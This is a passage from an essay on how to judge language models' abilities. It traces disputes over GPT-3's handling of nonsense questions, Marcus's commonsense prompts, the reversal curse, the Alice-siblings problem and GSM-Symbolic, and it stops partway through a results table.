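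Lacker's and Sabeti's experiments fill the top row of the two-by-two table. GPT-3 could spot nonsense much better than Lacker's test suggested, although it was far from reliable.

### Did the new prompt make the question easier?

Two years later, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported the same failure in The Economist. He wrote that GPT-3 gave solemn answers to absurd questions, and took this as a sign that it didn't understand the concepts in them. "rictic", a user of the forum LessWrong, replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022) with a version of Cammarata's prompt.

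Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was distinguishing usual questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. To test this, he added a third possible answer, "I don't know", and asked questions that were odd but meaningful. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. When it gave a definite answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis judged it better than chance on a very small sample, but "certainly not reliable".

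A commenter in the LessWrong thread accepted that the fix works but objected that warning the model about nonsense questions removes most of the difficulty. People rarely ask such questions, so a system that predicts text should start with a strong expectation that any question makes sense. Only someone who understands the subject will have enough evidence to overcome that expectation.

The commenter guessed that the announcement raises the starting probability of nonsense from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3. Suppose the model needs to be 80% confident before it objects, which means odds of 4 to 1. Starting from 1 in 3, or odds of 1 to 2, the evidence in the question has to multiply the odds by 8, compared with about 40,000 when starting from 1 in 10,000. Crude clues can provide a factor of 8, such as the fact that "transport" and "Egypt" seldom appear together in sensible text, but a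 factor of 40,000 requires something closer to understanding.

These figures are guesses, but they show how both sides could be right. The new prompt shows that GPT-3 can often sort sense from nonsense when told to look for it, while Hofstadter's examples show that it doesn't object without being told. We would likewise want to know both facts about a student who never notices a trick question in an exam but may find it easily when the teacher says there is one.

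Others in the same thread got different results from similar prompts. One found that GPT-3 called a question about Warren Harding's great-grandparents nonsense. Another changed the sampling settings so that the software generated twenty answers to each question and kept the most probable one. GPT-3 then mostly replied that there was no record of the obscure facts it was asked about, which is a much better response. But the new settings also made one answer worse. When asked whether ten elephants can fit in one Tesla, GPT-3 now said "yo be real", though it had earlier answered with a correct "No".

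### Gwern's dictum

Sabeti remarked that people can show that GPT-3 has an ability but can't show that it lacks one, since a slightly different prompt may produce a much better answer. In another post, *GPT-3* (2020), he wrote that a failure shows only that the prompt didn't work. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who was publishing his own experiments with GPT-3 at the time, wrote the best-known version of the idea, that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence. Gwern thought the question was whether any prompt works, and he blamed many of GPT-3's supposed failures on the people who wrote the prompts.

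One success proves that the model can pass (∃e S(m₀, e) in the earlier notation). Proving that it can't would mean showing that every prompt fails (∀e ¬S(m₀, e)), and nobody can try them all.

The dictum was a useful corrective in 2020, when people were judging GPT-3 on a single question typed into a default prompt, but it needs limits. If any prompt is allowed, the prompt can contain the answer, and a model then counts as knowing anything it can copy. The prompt must not supply the ability being tested, and the argument about GPT-3 saying when a question is nonsense is over whether Cammarata's prompt did. One correct sample can also be luck. GPT-3's output was usually partly random, so a correct answer picked from fifty samples is weaker evidence than a correct answer from a single sample.

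A model's failure can be evidence that it lacks an ability without proving it. Failure on hundreds of varied prompts, tried in good faith, is much stronger evidence than failure on one. Someone who ignores this can excuse any failure by any model, and when a successor passes, can always say that the old model had the ability all along and nobody found the right prompt.

### Marcus's prompts on newer models

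In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had completed badly. In its completions, two trophies on a table plus another made "five trophies", someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke "fluent Creole", and a broken water bottle left behind "roughly 6-8 drops of beer". Marcus called GPT-2 a monumental experiment testing the idea that a system can learn everything from data, without built-in structure, and wrote that "so far it has failed". He thought it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

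That August, Marcus and Davis (2020) made similar complaints about GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review. One of their prompts described a thirsty person with a bad cold who has absentmindedly poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it, then added, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis found it depressing that GPT-3 had the same weaknesses as GPT-2.

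Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, gave fifteen of these prompts, unchanged, to the latest version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking is. Alexander scored it 4.5 out of 6 on the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. It now answered that there were three trophies, and in its continuation of the grape juice prompt, the drinker took a cautious sip to see if the juice had ruined the taste. Alexander also tried a similar example for each of the GPT-2 prompts, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's list, and found no sign of that.

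Since the wording stayed the same, these results belong in the bottom-left cell, with the new model and the old prompt. A few belong in the bottom-right cell, with the new model and a new prompt. The new model still described a person from Trenton as speaking fluent Spanish. Alexander thought this was a sensible guess, because native English speakers seldom tell each other that they speak English. When he rewrote the prompt to make it clearly a reasoning question, the model answered "English". He didn't report trying the rewritten prompt on GPT-2, so his results don't show whether GPT-2 would have passed too.

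According to the essay's full title, "AI size" solves such flubs, but the essay's results don't quite show that. The version of GPT-3 available in 2022 had been further trained to follow instructions, so size was not the only change. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is better evidence that size helps, since GPT-3 was roughly a hundred times larger and otherwise much the same. An earlier retest on LessWrong, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, reported that GPT-3 handled all of Marcus's GPT-2 examples well, though it was one person's informal trial.

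### The argument from the track record

Alexander's main argument was that these failures followed a pattern. A company releases an impressive model. A critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that it fails and argues that they need true intelligence, which the model lacks. A year or two later, a bigger model of the same kind does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander had seen this happen twice and expected it to happen again, and he had bet a reader that image generators would soon stop making their own silly mistakes.

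He acknowledged that the argument had limits. Upgrading ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, so that it no longer says "Hello" in the middle of a long conversation would remove one objection but wouldn't make ELIZA intelligent. So fixing a mistake doesn't refute the claim that something deeper was missing. It only shows that the mistake was a poor illustration of that claim.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), agreed that the models had improved and that some of the examples no longer worked, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He argued that the examples, whatever their exact wording, showed that these systems have no model of the world, and so anyone who tries can find new failures in physical, social and practical reasoning. Earlier that year, researchers had found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores on some reasoning tests. Marcus gave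 a new example in which Davis added the phrase to a question about when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3 allowed a few hours to bury the cow and nine months for a new one to be born, and answered nine months.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find lots of failures within a day. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) because he expected them to succeed.

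The refusal is revealing because both men predicted the same outcome. "New mistakes always appear" could be true at almost any rate of progress. Suppose two people can try 500 prompts in a day. A model that fails one in ten of them will produce 50 glaring errors, and a much better one that fails one in a hundred will still produce five, enough for an article. (Those rates are invented, and people who know where to look will find errors more often.) To learn whether the underlying problem is shrinking, we need to know how often each model fails on questions that were not chosen for having made a model fail.

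### A rerun of the whole list

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. They ran their whole 2020 set on the new version, a checkpoint called text-davinci-002.

| Result | 2020 version, 157 tests | 2022 version, 80 tests |
|---|---|---|
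| Success | 71 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Failure | 70 (45%) | 32 (40%) |
| Flawed answer | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

Some answers had got worse. On a prompt about six frogs on a log, where two leave and three join, the 2020 version gave the correct total of seven and the 2022 version gave five. Davis and Marcus granted that the 2022 version produced far fewer bizarre answers and went off topic less, but on their strict marking the improvement was slight.

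Their point about selection is strong. GPT-3's answers varied from run to run, so retrying the prompts it had failed would produce some successes even if nothing had changed. As an extreme case, suppose the old model passed every prompt with a probability of 45%, independently each time. It would then pass at least four of six previously failed prompts about a quarter of the time. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the true effect is smaller, but it is still a good reason not to conclude much from six examples.

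The rerun is weak evidence too. The gap between 45% and 50% is smaller than the sampling error, which is about seven percentage points for sets of this size. The set was also never meant to measure progress. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) explained that they had designed the prompts to be difficult. They had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out those it answered reasonably. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged anyone from using the set as a benchmark. Some of their marking was also severe. In one test, a diner has no spoon for a bowl of soup. The new model suggested asking the waiter for a spoon or, failing that, a fork, and they marked the answer as a failure because of the fork.

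In the same record, whether GPT-3 failed a prompt sometimes depended on the sampling setting, which neither side made much of. Marcus and Davis had no access to GPT-3 in 2020, so the researcher Douglas Summers-Stay ran their prompts for them, nearly all at two settings. One always picked the most probable continuation and the other allowed some randomness. In one prompt, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. The first setting produced a suggestion to saw the door in half, which the article featured prominently. The second produced a suggestion to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In another prompt, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The random setting led to a digression about the Cremation Association of North America, while the other gave a sensible answer in which the cigarette butt gets stuck in the glass.

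Alexander counted both prompts among the four that the original GPT-3 had failed and the newer one got fully right. But the original had already passed each of them once, so for these two items the top-right cell, where the old model gets a different elicitation, contains a success. One pass in two tries is well short of reliable, so the newer model may still have been better at them.

### What fixed mistakes show about a method

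GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared an architecture and a training objective, so when GPT-3 adds up the trophies correctly, it shows that text prediction can produce that answer. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus replied that he had never claimed proof, only that the failures of very large and expensive models were evidence for trying something else. That is a fair description of what he had written, and it makes the argument about how strong the evidence was.

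It was weak on the most important question, what larger models would do. Alexander's second essay compared the models with the human brain by size. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and GPT-3 had about a hundred billion. A rough and admittedly irresponsible figure for the brain is 100 trillion. By that estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. It is hard to see how those two results could rule out success at the size of a brain. Alexander also asked a five-year-old the fifteen questions, and the child scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. People don't take a child's mistakes as evidence that the brain is the wrong kind of machine for reasoning.

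But the track record can't show that scale is enough. Alexander imagined an ideal test of reasoning on which GPT-2 scores 20% and GPT-3 scores 40%, and asked why some later GPT shouldn't score 100%. Those two scores fit a curve that levels off at 60% just as well as a line that reaches 100%. Marcus cited BIG-bench, a collection of tests by 442 authors released that same week. The BIG-bench paper reported that some abilities improved steadily with model size and others did not, and predicted that the others would need new approaches as well as scale.

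Selection also distorts the evidence on the other side. People remember the mistakes that a new model fixed, because somebody goes back and checks the famous ones. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it answered all fifteen of Alexander's prompts correctly, but by then the prompts had been all over the internet, and critics could reasonably suspect that they were in the training data. Lists of failures, in turn, tend to leave out successes. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis described his new examples as somewhat cherry-picked and mentioned that he had left out about ten correct answers to one kind of prompt.

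So a record of fixed mistakes is good evidence that the next list of the current model's simple failures will also be mostly out of date within a couple of years. It is weaker evidence that the same method will eventually do everything. By the end of the exchange, the two men differed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Marcus put the chance that human-level AI would need a paradigm shift at 90%, and Alexander's forecasts implied 60%. They were further apart on whether it would need built-in symbol manipulation, which Marcus put at 80% and Alexander at 34%. Marcus also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was only bigger could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. The condition that the model be only bigger mattered a great deal later, when he defended a claim about "pure" language models.

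### Nested sentences: a larger model and a prompt

Yair Lakretz, Théo Desbordes and colleagues made a more careful claim about grammar in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021). They tested sentences in which one clause sits inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". The outer subject, "keys", needs the plural verb "are", and the inner subject, "man", needs the singular "holds". To test a model, a researcher stops the sentence just before a verb and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the singular or the plural form, a choice that guessing would get right half the time.

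Four transformers of GPT-2's generation were nearly perfect when the inner clause was short, as in "The keys that the man holds are red", and did better than people had in earlier experiments. Adding three words, like "near the cabinet", between the inner subject and its verb pushed them below chance on that verb. A score below 50% means that something misled them, probably the other nouns, since some may take a different verb form from "man". People had also made many errors, but they did better than the models on the long version. Lakretz and colleagues concluded from these four checkpoints that transformers in general have a weakness in processing recursive structure, which is a claim about the method.

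Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind replied in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022). He noticed that the comparison was unequal because the people had received instructions and training before the test, while the models had been tested without preparation. So he gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, a short prompt of example sentences, which contained much less material than the human training. With this prompt, Chinchilla consistently made fewer errors than the people had, and it also handled sentences nested more deeply than any in the human experiments. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

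This is the typical dispute described earlier, with a failure at the top left of the table and a success at the bottom right. Chinchilla is nearly fifty times the size of the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It was also trained on far more text and was given the examples. Its success refutes the broad claim about transformers, because Chinchilla is a transformer trained to predict text, but it doesn't show that the models Lakretz tested could have done the same with a better prompt.

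Lampinen isolated the effect of the prompt in one comparison by also running Chinchilla without the examples, and it did worse on the difficult sentences. So some of Chinchilla's success came from the way it was prompted. But his main comparison doesn't include a run in which one of the older models gets his prompt, which would matter most to Lakretz's claim about those models. They might well have still failed, since smaller models generally make less use of examples in a prompt, but that is a guess.

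Whether a test is fair to the models is a separate question from what explains their results. Lampinen was right that a comparison with trained people calls for some equivalent of training, but that applies to any model and would have been just as good a reason to give the prompt to GPT-2.

The disputes fill the table like this, with "old" and "new" referring to the model and the elicitation in each dispute:

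| Dispute | Old model, old elicitation | Old model, new elicitation | New model, old elicitation | New model, new elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense questions | GPT-3 answered them as if they made sense | Flagged 14 of 15 in Sabeti's test | Same failure reported by Hofstadter | Better than chance but unreliable, according to Davis |
| Nine prompts that GPT-2 failed | 0 of 9 | Missing | 5 to 7 of 9 | Some remaining errors corrected by rewording |
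| Six prompts that GPT-3 failed | 0 of 6 | At least 2 passed once at another sampling setting | 4.5 of 6 | Missing |
| Nested sentences | Below chance on the long inner clause | Missing | Chinchilla without examples, worse than with them | Chinchilla with examples, better than the people tested |

The zeros in the first column are there by construction, since Alexander chose prompts that the old model had failed.

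### Retired models

Outsiders can still fill some of the empty cells. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019, so anyone with a decent graphics card can give it Alexander's reworded prompts or Lampinen's examples. DeepMind never released Chinchilla, so outsiders can't repeat the other half of Lampinen's comparison.

Outsiders can no longer test the original GPT-3. They could use it only through OpenAI's servers, and the company announced in July 2023 that it would retire the original models and several later versions, including text-davinci-002, which it did on January 4, 2024. Marcus complained that OpenAI never gave him and Davis the access it had promised in 2020. The company opened GPT-3 to everyone only in November 2021, so the general public had a little over two years to test it.

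OpenAI suggested that users of the original model, "davinci", move to "davinci-002". This is a different checkpoint, so testing it can't show for certain how the original would have behaved. The model name "text-davinci-002" is also easy to mistake for the original. Alexander and his critics often wrote "GPT-3" for checkpoints two years apart, so someone reading an old claim about "GPT-3" may not be able to tell which checkpoint it describes.

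Companies retire models because each one takes up expensive hardware and most customers want the newest. Now that the original GPT-3 is retired, only OpenAI could check a claim that it would have passed a test with better prompting, and only if the company has kept the weights. Others can only look for old transcripts, or try the prompt on an open model of similar age and size and treat the result as indirect evidence. GPT-3's pass on the dining table problem is on record only because Marcus and Davis published all 157 of their results, with the settings, including those that didn't help their case.

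## The reversal curse: testing a training method instead of one model

In the disputes over GPT-2 and GPT-3, people tested finished models without knowing what was in the training text. A wrong answer might have come from the method, or the text might have lacked the relevant fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by inventing facts and training models on them.

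From the start, "The Reversal Curse" made a claim about a method, covering autoregressive language models, which predict each token from the tokens before it, as GPT-3 did and nearly all chatbots do. If such a model learns "A is B" from its training text, it does not also learn "B is A". Someone who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was, but a model that has only seen the name come before the description can't.

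### Invented celebrities and real ones

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They sorted the facts into three groups of 30. In one group the name always came first, in another the description always came first, and in the third the models saw both orders, in separate documents. The third group was there to help, since a model might learn from it that facts of this kind work both ways round. Each fact also appeared in 30 different wordings. They fine-tuned GPT-3 in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and then asked questions in both directions. The largest model scored as follows:

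| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is partly down to marking, because a model is less likely to reproduce a whole description exactly than a name.)

A model could score zero and still have partly learned the connection, so they also checked whether the description made the right name any more probable than a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of the 12 fine-tuned models they tested, three of each size. In 11 of the 12, the random name was slightly more probable on average. Different training settings didn't help, and neither did a larger dataset of 40,000 documents. Meta's Llama-1 models failed in the same way.

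The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. They asked it to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. Then they asked it to name a child of each parent. It succeeded for 33% of the pairs, even though it got ten tries at each and needed only one right answer. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. The gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%, because the second question covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction.

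This is still the weaker of the two tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal information about private individuals. Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry, but Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from the test on real celebrities tentative.

### Why training the models makes the conclusion broader

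If the researchers had only asked GPT-4 about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it might have failed because it had read little about her, because of its privacy training, or because the question was badly worded. Using invented facts rules out the first two explanations. The researchers know that the model saw the fact, because they put it in the training data, and that it learned the fact, because it answers correctly in the original order. They also know that it never saw the reverse. The comparison of probabilities makes the third explanation less likely too, since a link from the description to the name should have raised the name's probability at least a little, even if the question was badly worded.

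Someone who prompts GPT-4 is also testing only one checkpoint, while Berglund and colleagues tested many checkpoints produced by the same method, varying the model size, family and training settings. If the method could produce the reversal, we would expect some sign of it in at least one of them, so these failures are much stronger evidence of a limit in the method than one model's failure on one prompt.

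The reversal curse also has a plausible mechanism. Training on "A is B" adjusts the weights to make B more probable after A, but does not reward making A more probable after B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of this by Zhu and colleagues for a simplified one-layer transformer. As training continues, the probability of the forward answer approaches 1, while the reverse answer never becomes more probable than a random guess.

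The experiment's main weakness is that fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences differs from pretraining on much of the internet. Berglund and colleagues cite two other studies that partly address this. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on synthetic data and found the same complete failure. Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much training documents influenced the predictions of pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters, and found that documents with the facts in the reverse order had far less influence. Berglund and colleagues still accept that "there could always be a setting in which models avoid the Reversal Curse".

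### What the models can still do

The reversal curse is a failure to recall a fact from the weights in an order that training didn't cover. It doesn't show that language models can't grasp that "B is A" follows from "A is B". When Berglund and colleagues put the statement in the prompt, along with three worked examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model reversed it almost every time.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two situations directly. They either put the whole dataset of invented celebrities in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on it. To score a reversal, they checked whether the model gave the right name a higher probability than each of three wrong ones. With the dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, it scored close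 to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it gave higher probabilities to names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the question.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on one of their datasets. It described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles full of connected facts, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. They attribute this exception to the connections between facts. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also read that eagles have wings. Most real knowledge is connected like this, so tests with isolated facts probably exaggerate how often the problem arises in practice. However, they fine-tuned only one language model, so their evidence about other models comes from earlier work.

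A scaffold could also get round the problem without changing the weights. It could ask the fine-tuned model to describe each invented celebrity in turn, then pick the one whose description matches. That would often find Daphne Barrington, because each question runs in the direction the model learned. So even for these checkpoints, the "cannot" applies to direct recall, not to every kind of elicitation.

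### Training that removes the curse

The simplest remedy is to train the model on each fact in both directions. Lampinen and colleagues asked a language model to write rephrasings and reversals of each training sentence, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on the reversals as a model with the facts in its prompt.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta instead trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). Reversing all the words turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so the better versions keep names, or short random stretches of text, in their usual order. On biographies of invented people, the share of full names a model could recall from six details about the person rose from 0% to 99%, but it stayed at 0% when the only clue was the date of birth.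 The gains were small for real celebrities. Given the parent's name, a reverse-trained model with 1.4 billion parameters named the celebrity on its first try 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computing power.

Other researchers changed the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea further with LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The training procedure hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to restore them from the words on both sides. To answer a question, the model starts with a blank answer and fills it in over several steps.

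Nie and colleagues tested it on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, asking for the line before or after a given one.

| Model | Previous line | Next line | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 42.4% | 48.8% | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 38.0% | 75.9% | 37.9 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 34.3% | 82.7% | 48.4 |

LLaDA does almost as well backwards as forwards, mainly because it does much worse than Qwen at the forward task. When asked for the previous line, it beats Qwen by 4.4 points, which could be chance with 496 pairs. They are also finished models with different training data, so comparing them has the weakness that Berglund and colleagues avoided.

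In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) ran a controlled comparison on four sets of new facts. Ordinary next-token training left reversal accuracy near zero on all of them. They then trained Gemma, an autoregressive model from Google, on examples in which each full sentence followed a copy of itself with some words hidden. On the set about invented celebrities, Gemma's accuracy rose to 45%, while BERT, an older and smaller model trained to fill in blanks, reached 86%. When the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where they could run this check. This shows that the model has to predict A from B at some point in training.

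They also looked inside the models. If a model stored one fact that it could use in both directions, its internal activity for "A is B" and "B is A" should be similar. They found that the two were far apart, as if the model had learned two separate facts, though their methods could detect only simple, linear relationships. Jeon and colleagues' theory fits this finding quite well. In their one-layer diffusion model, one number represents how strongly B suggests A, wherever the two words appear, and position affects only how strongly the blank attends to B. Learning to fill in "___ is B" therefore also helps with "B is ___". A separate number represents how strongly A suggests B, and training a model to fill in blanks can train both.

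All these remedies train the model to predict A from B, so they leave open whether an autoregressive model could answer reverse questions without that training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that one can. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples. Besides forward facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the training data included empty statements such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". None of these statements identifies Bob's wife. The model still answered about half of the reverse questions correctly, while a model trained only on the forward facts answered none correctly.

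Ma and colleagues proved that the idea works in a one-layer transformer under certain assumptions. Training tends towards the simplest weights that fit the data, and once the data includes the empty statements, those weights also encode the reverse fact. The effect is fragile in the real model. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names, and a plainer wording of the same statements didn't work at all.

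In the earlier notation, this is an m that passes, so it refutes the claim that no autoregressive transformer can learn to reverse a fact without seeing the reverse. It doesn't contradict the original finding, because Ma and colleagues changed the kind of data, which is part of the method. Ordinary next-token training on isolated facts in one order still scored zero in their experiment, more than two years after Berglund and colleagues first reported the failure.

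### Alice's brother and his sisters

Few researchers can train large models, and outsiders can only prompt closed ones. They can still argue for a claim about a method by showing that many models fail in the same way. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, using a problem they had first released in May 2024. In the problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

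The researchers made four versions of the question with different small numbers, none harder than the others, and tested each model on each version at least 30 times with several kinds of prompt. The models included GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and the main open-weight models of the time, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Most averaged less than 40% correct, and some never gave a correct answer. GPT-4o did best with 59%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 51% and GPT-4 with 48%.

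The averages hide large swings between versions of the problem. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, though only the numbers had changed. Prompts that asked it to think carefully didn't remove these swings. To check that the models could do the separate steps, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of the family and asked easier questions, such as how many girls there are in total. The answer is also M + 1, and the models handled this question well in every version. So they could read the numbers, do the addition and count Alice as a girl, but they couldn't reliably combine these steps to answer the question about her brother.

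The reasoning models of early 2025 did better but were still unreliable. Because the original problem was public by then, the researchers tested them on variants, including one about male and female friends instead of siblings. The results often did not match the models' scores on MATH-500, a set of much harder high-school competition problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
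| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Two of OpenAI's closed models, o1-preview and o3-mini, are the exceptions. They averaged above 70% across the friends problem and two harder variants, and their scores changed only a little between versions of a problem. (The paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models with strong swings, but the detailed results don't support that.) Nezhurina and colleagues say they can't rule out that these models had seen the problems in training.

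The researchers have better grounds to suspect a leak with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the original problem. It solved the original almost perfectly but did much worse on an unpublished variant that mentions both Alice and Bob. A small Llama model showed the same pattern after the researchers fine-tuned it on the original problem, so leaked questions could produce it. They have no comparable evidence for o1-preview and o3-mini. If they discount every success by a closed model because the problem might have leaked, no closed model can count against the claim.

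The study shows that high benchmark scores were a poor guide to how reliably the models of 2024 and early 2025 handled a simple problem. It gives much less support to a claim about language models in general. As in the Stanford study, the models were far from independent trials, and the researchers did not control their training, so the cause could be the objective, the data or the later fine-tuning. Reasoning models with 32 billion parameters also mostly beat conventional ones more than ten times their size, which suggests that the cause isn't something all the models share. Although the paper appeared in January 2026, the newest leading models in it, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were already a year old, so its results don't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

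### Is uneven ability built into language models?

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, made the general version of the argument from persistence in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. "Jagged" means that AI systems do brilliantly on some problems and fail on others that look much the same to us. Mitchell accepts that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But they still get some elementary-school problems wrong, answer differently when the wording changes, and write confident summaries of books that don't exist. One of Mitchell's examples comes from Apple's GSM-Symbolic study, which also varies simple problems. These failures have persisted as the systems improved, and Mitchell thinks they arguably come from "the intrinsic limitations of LLMs".

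Mitchell attributes this to how the models learn. People seek out information, act on the world to see what happens, and have bodies and goals of their own, so the consequences matter to them, whereas a language model passively predicts the next token. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, as saying that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is very fundamental. His view carries some weight because he did as much as anyone to build them.

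The best reply is that the general description persists while the particular failures keep changing. A machine will be somewhat jagged as long as its strengths and weaknesses don't match ours, and it could become extremely reliable and still be jagged. As with Marcus's offer to find new mistakes in GPT-4, we need to know how often the failures happen, and the essay has no figures comparing one generation of models with the next.

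It also lacks an experiment like the one in which Coda-Forno and colleagues stopped hiding the name and accuracy fell to zero. To trace jaggedness to passive prediction, someone would have to train similar models with and without the kind of active learning Mitchell describes, then compare how uneven they are. Testing finished chatbots can't settle this because, as Mitchell explains, companies train them further on human feedback and other material, so they are "not simply language models". Ma and colleagues partly overcame the reversal curse by adding a few empty sentences to the training data, even though controlled experiments and a proof had made it look like a good candidate for an intrinsic limit.

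None of this weakens Mitchell's advice to be careful about trusting a system whose failures are hard to predict. A hospital has the same problem whether the cause is next-token prediction or a gap in last year's training data. The cause does matter for forecasting. For that, researchers can measure how much each new model's performance varies between equivalent questions, provided they write new problems each time. Nezhurina and colleagues found large variation for DeepSeek-R1 and small variation for o3-mini, two reasoning models released within a fortnight of each other.

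## GSM-Symbolic: a result about 2024 models still cited in 2026

The puzzle about Alice's brother showed how much accuracy can vary when only the numbers in a question change. In October 2024 a team at Apple reported a similar experiment on a hundred school arithmetic problems and concluded that language models probably don't reason. People still cite the result as a description of current models. Unusually, others have since redone the statistics and repeated part of the experiment on one of the original checkpoints, so we can say a good deal about what went wrong and for which models.

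### A hundred templates and five small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, started from GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Models may have seen these problems in training, so a high score might reflect memory. The researchers turned 100 of them into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers and rules about what can fill them (for instance, a division has to come out whole). They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems. They tested 25 models, mostly small open-weight ones, with eight worked examples in the prompt and an instruction to think step by step.

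GSM-Symbolic includes a harder version in which each problem has an added clause that looks relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis from Sunday's count and got a total of 185.

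The added clauses did far more damage than the new names and numbers:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added | Drop from the clause, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
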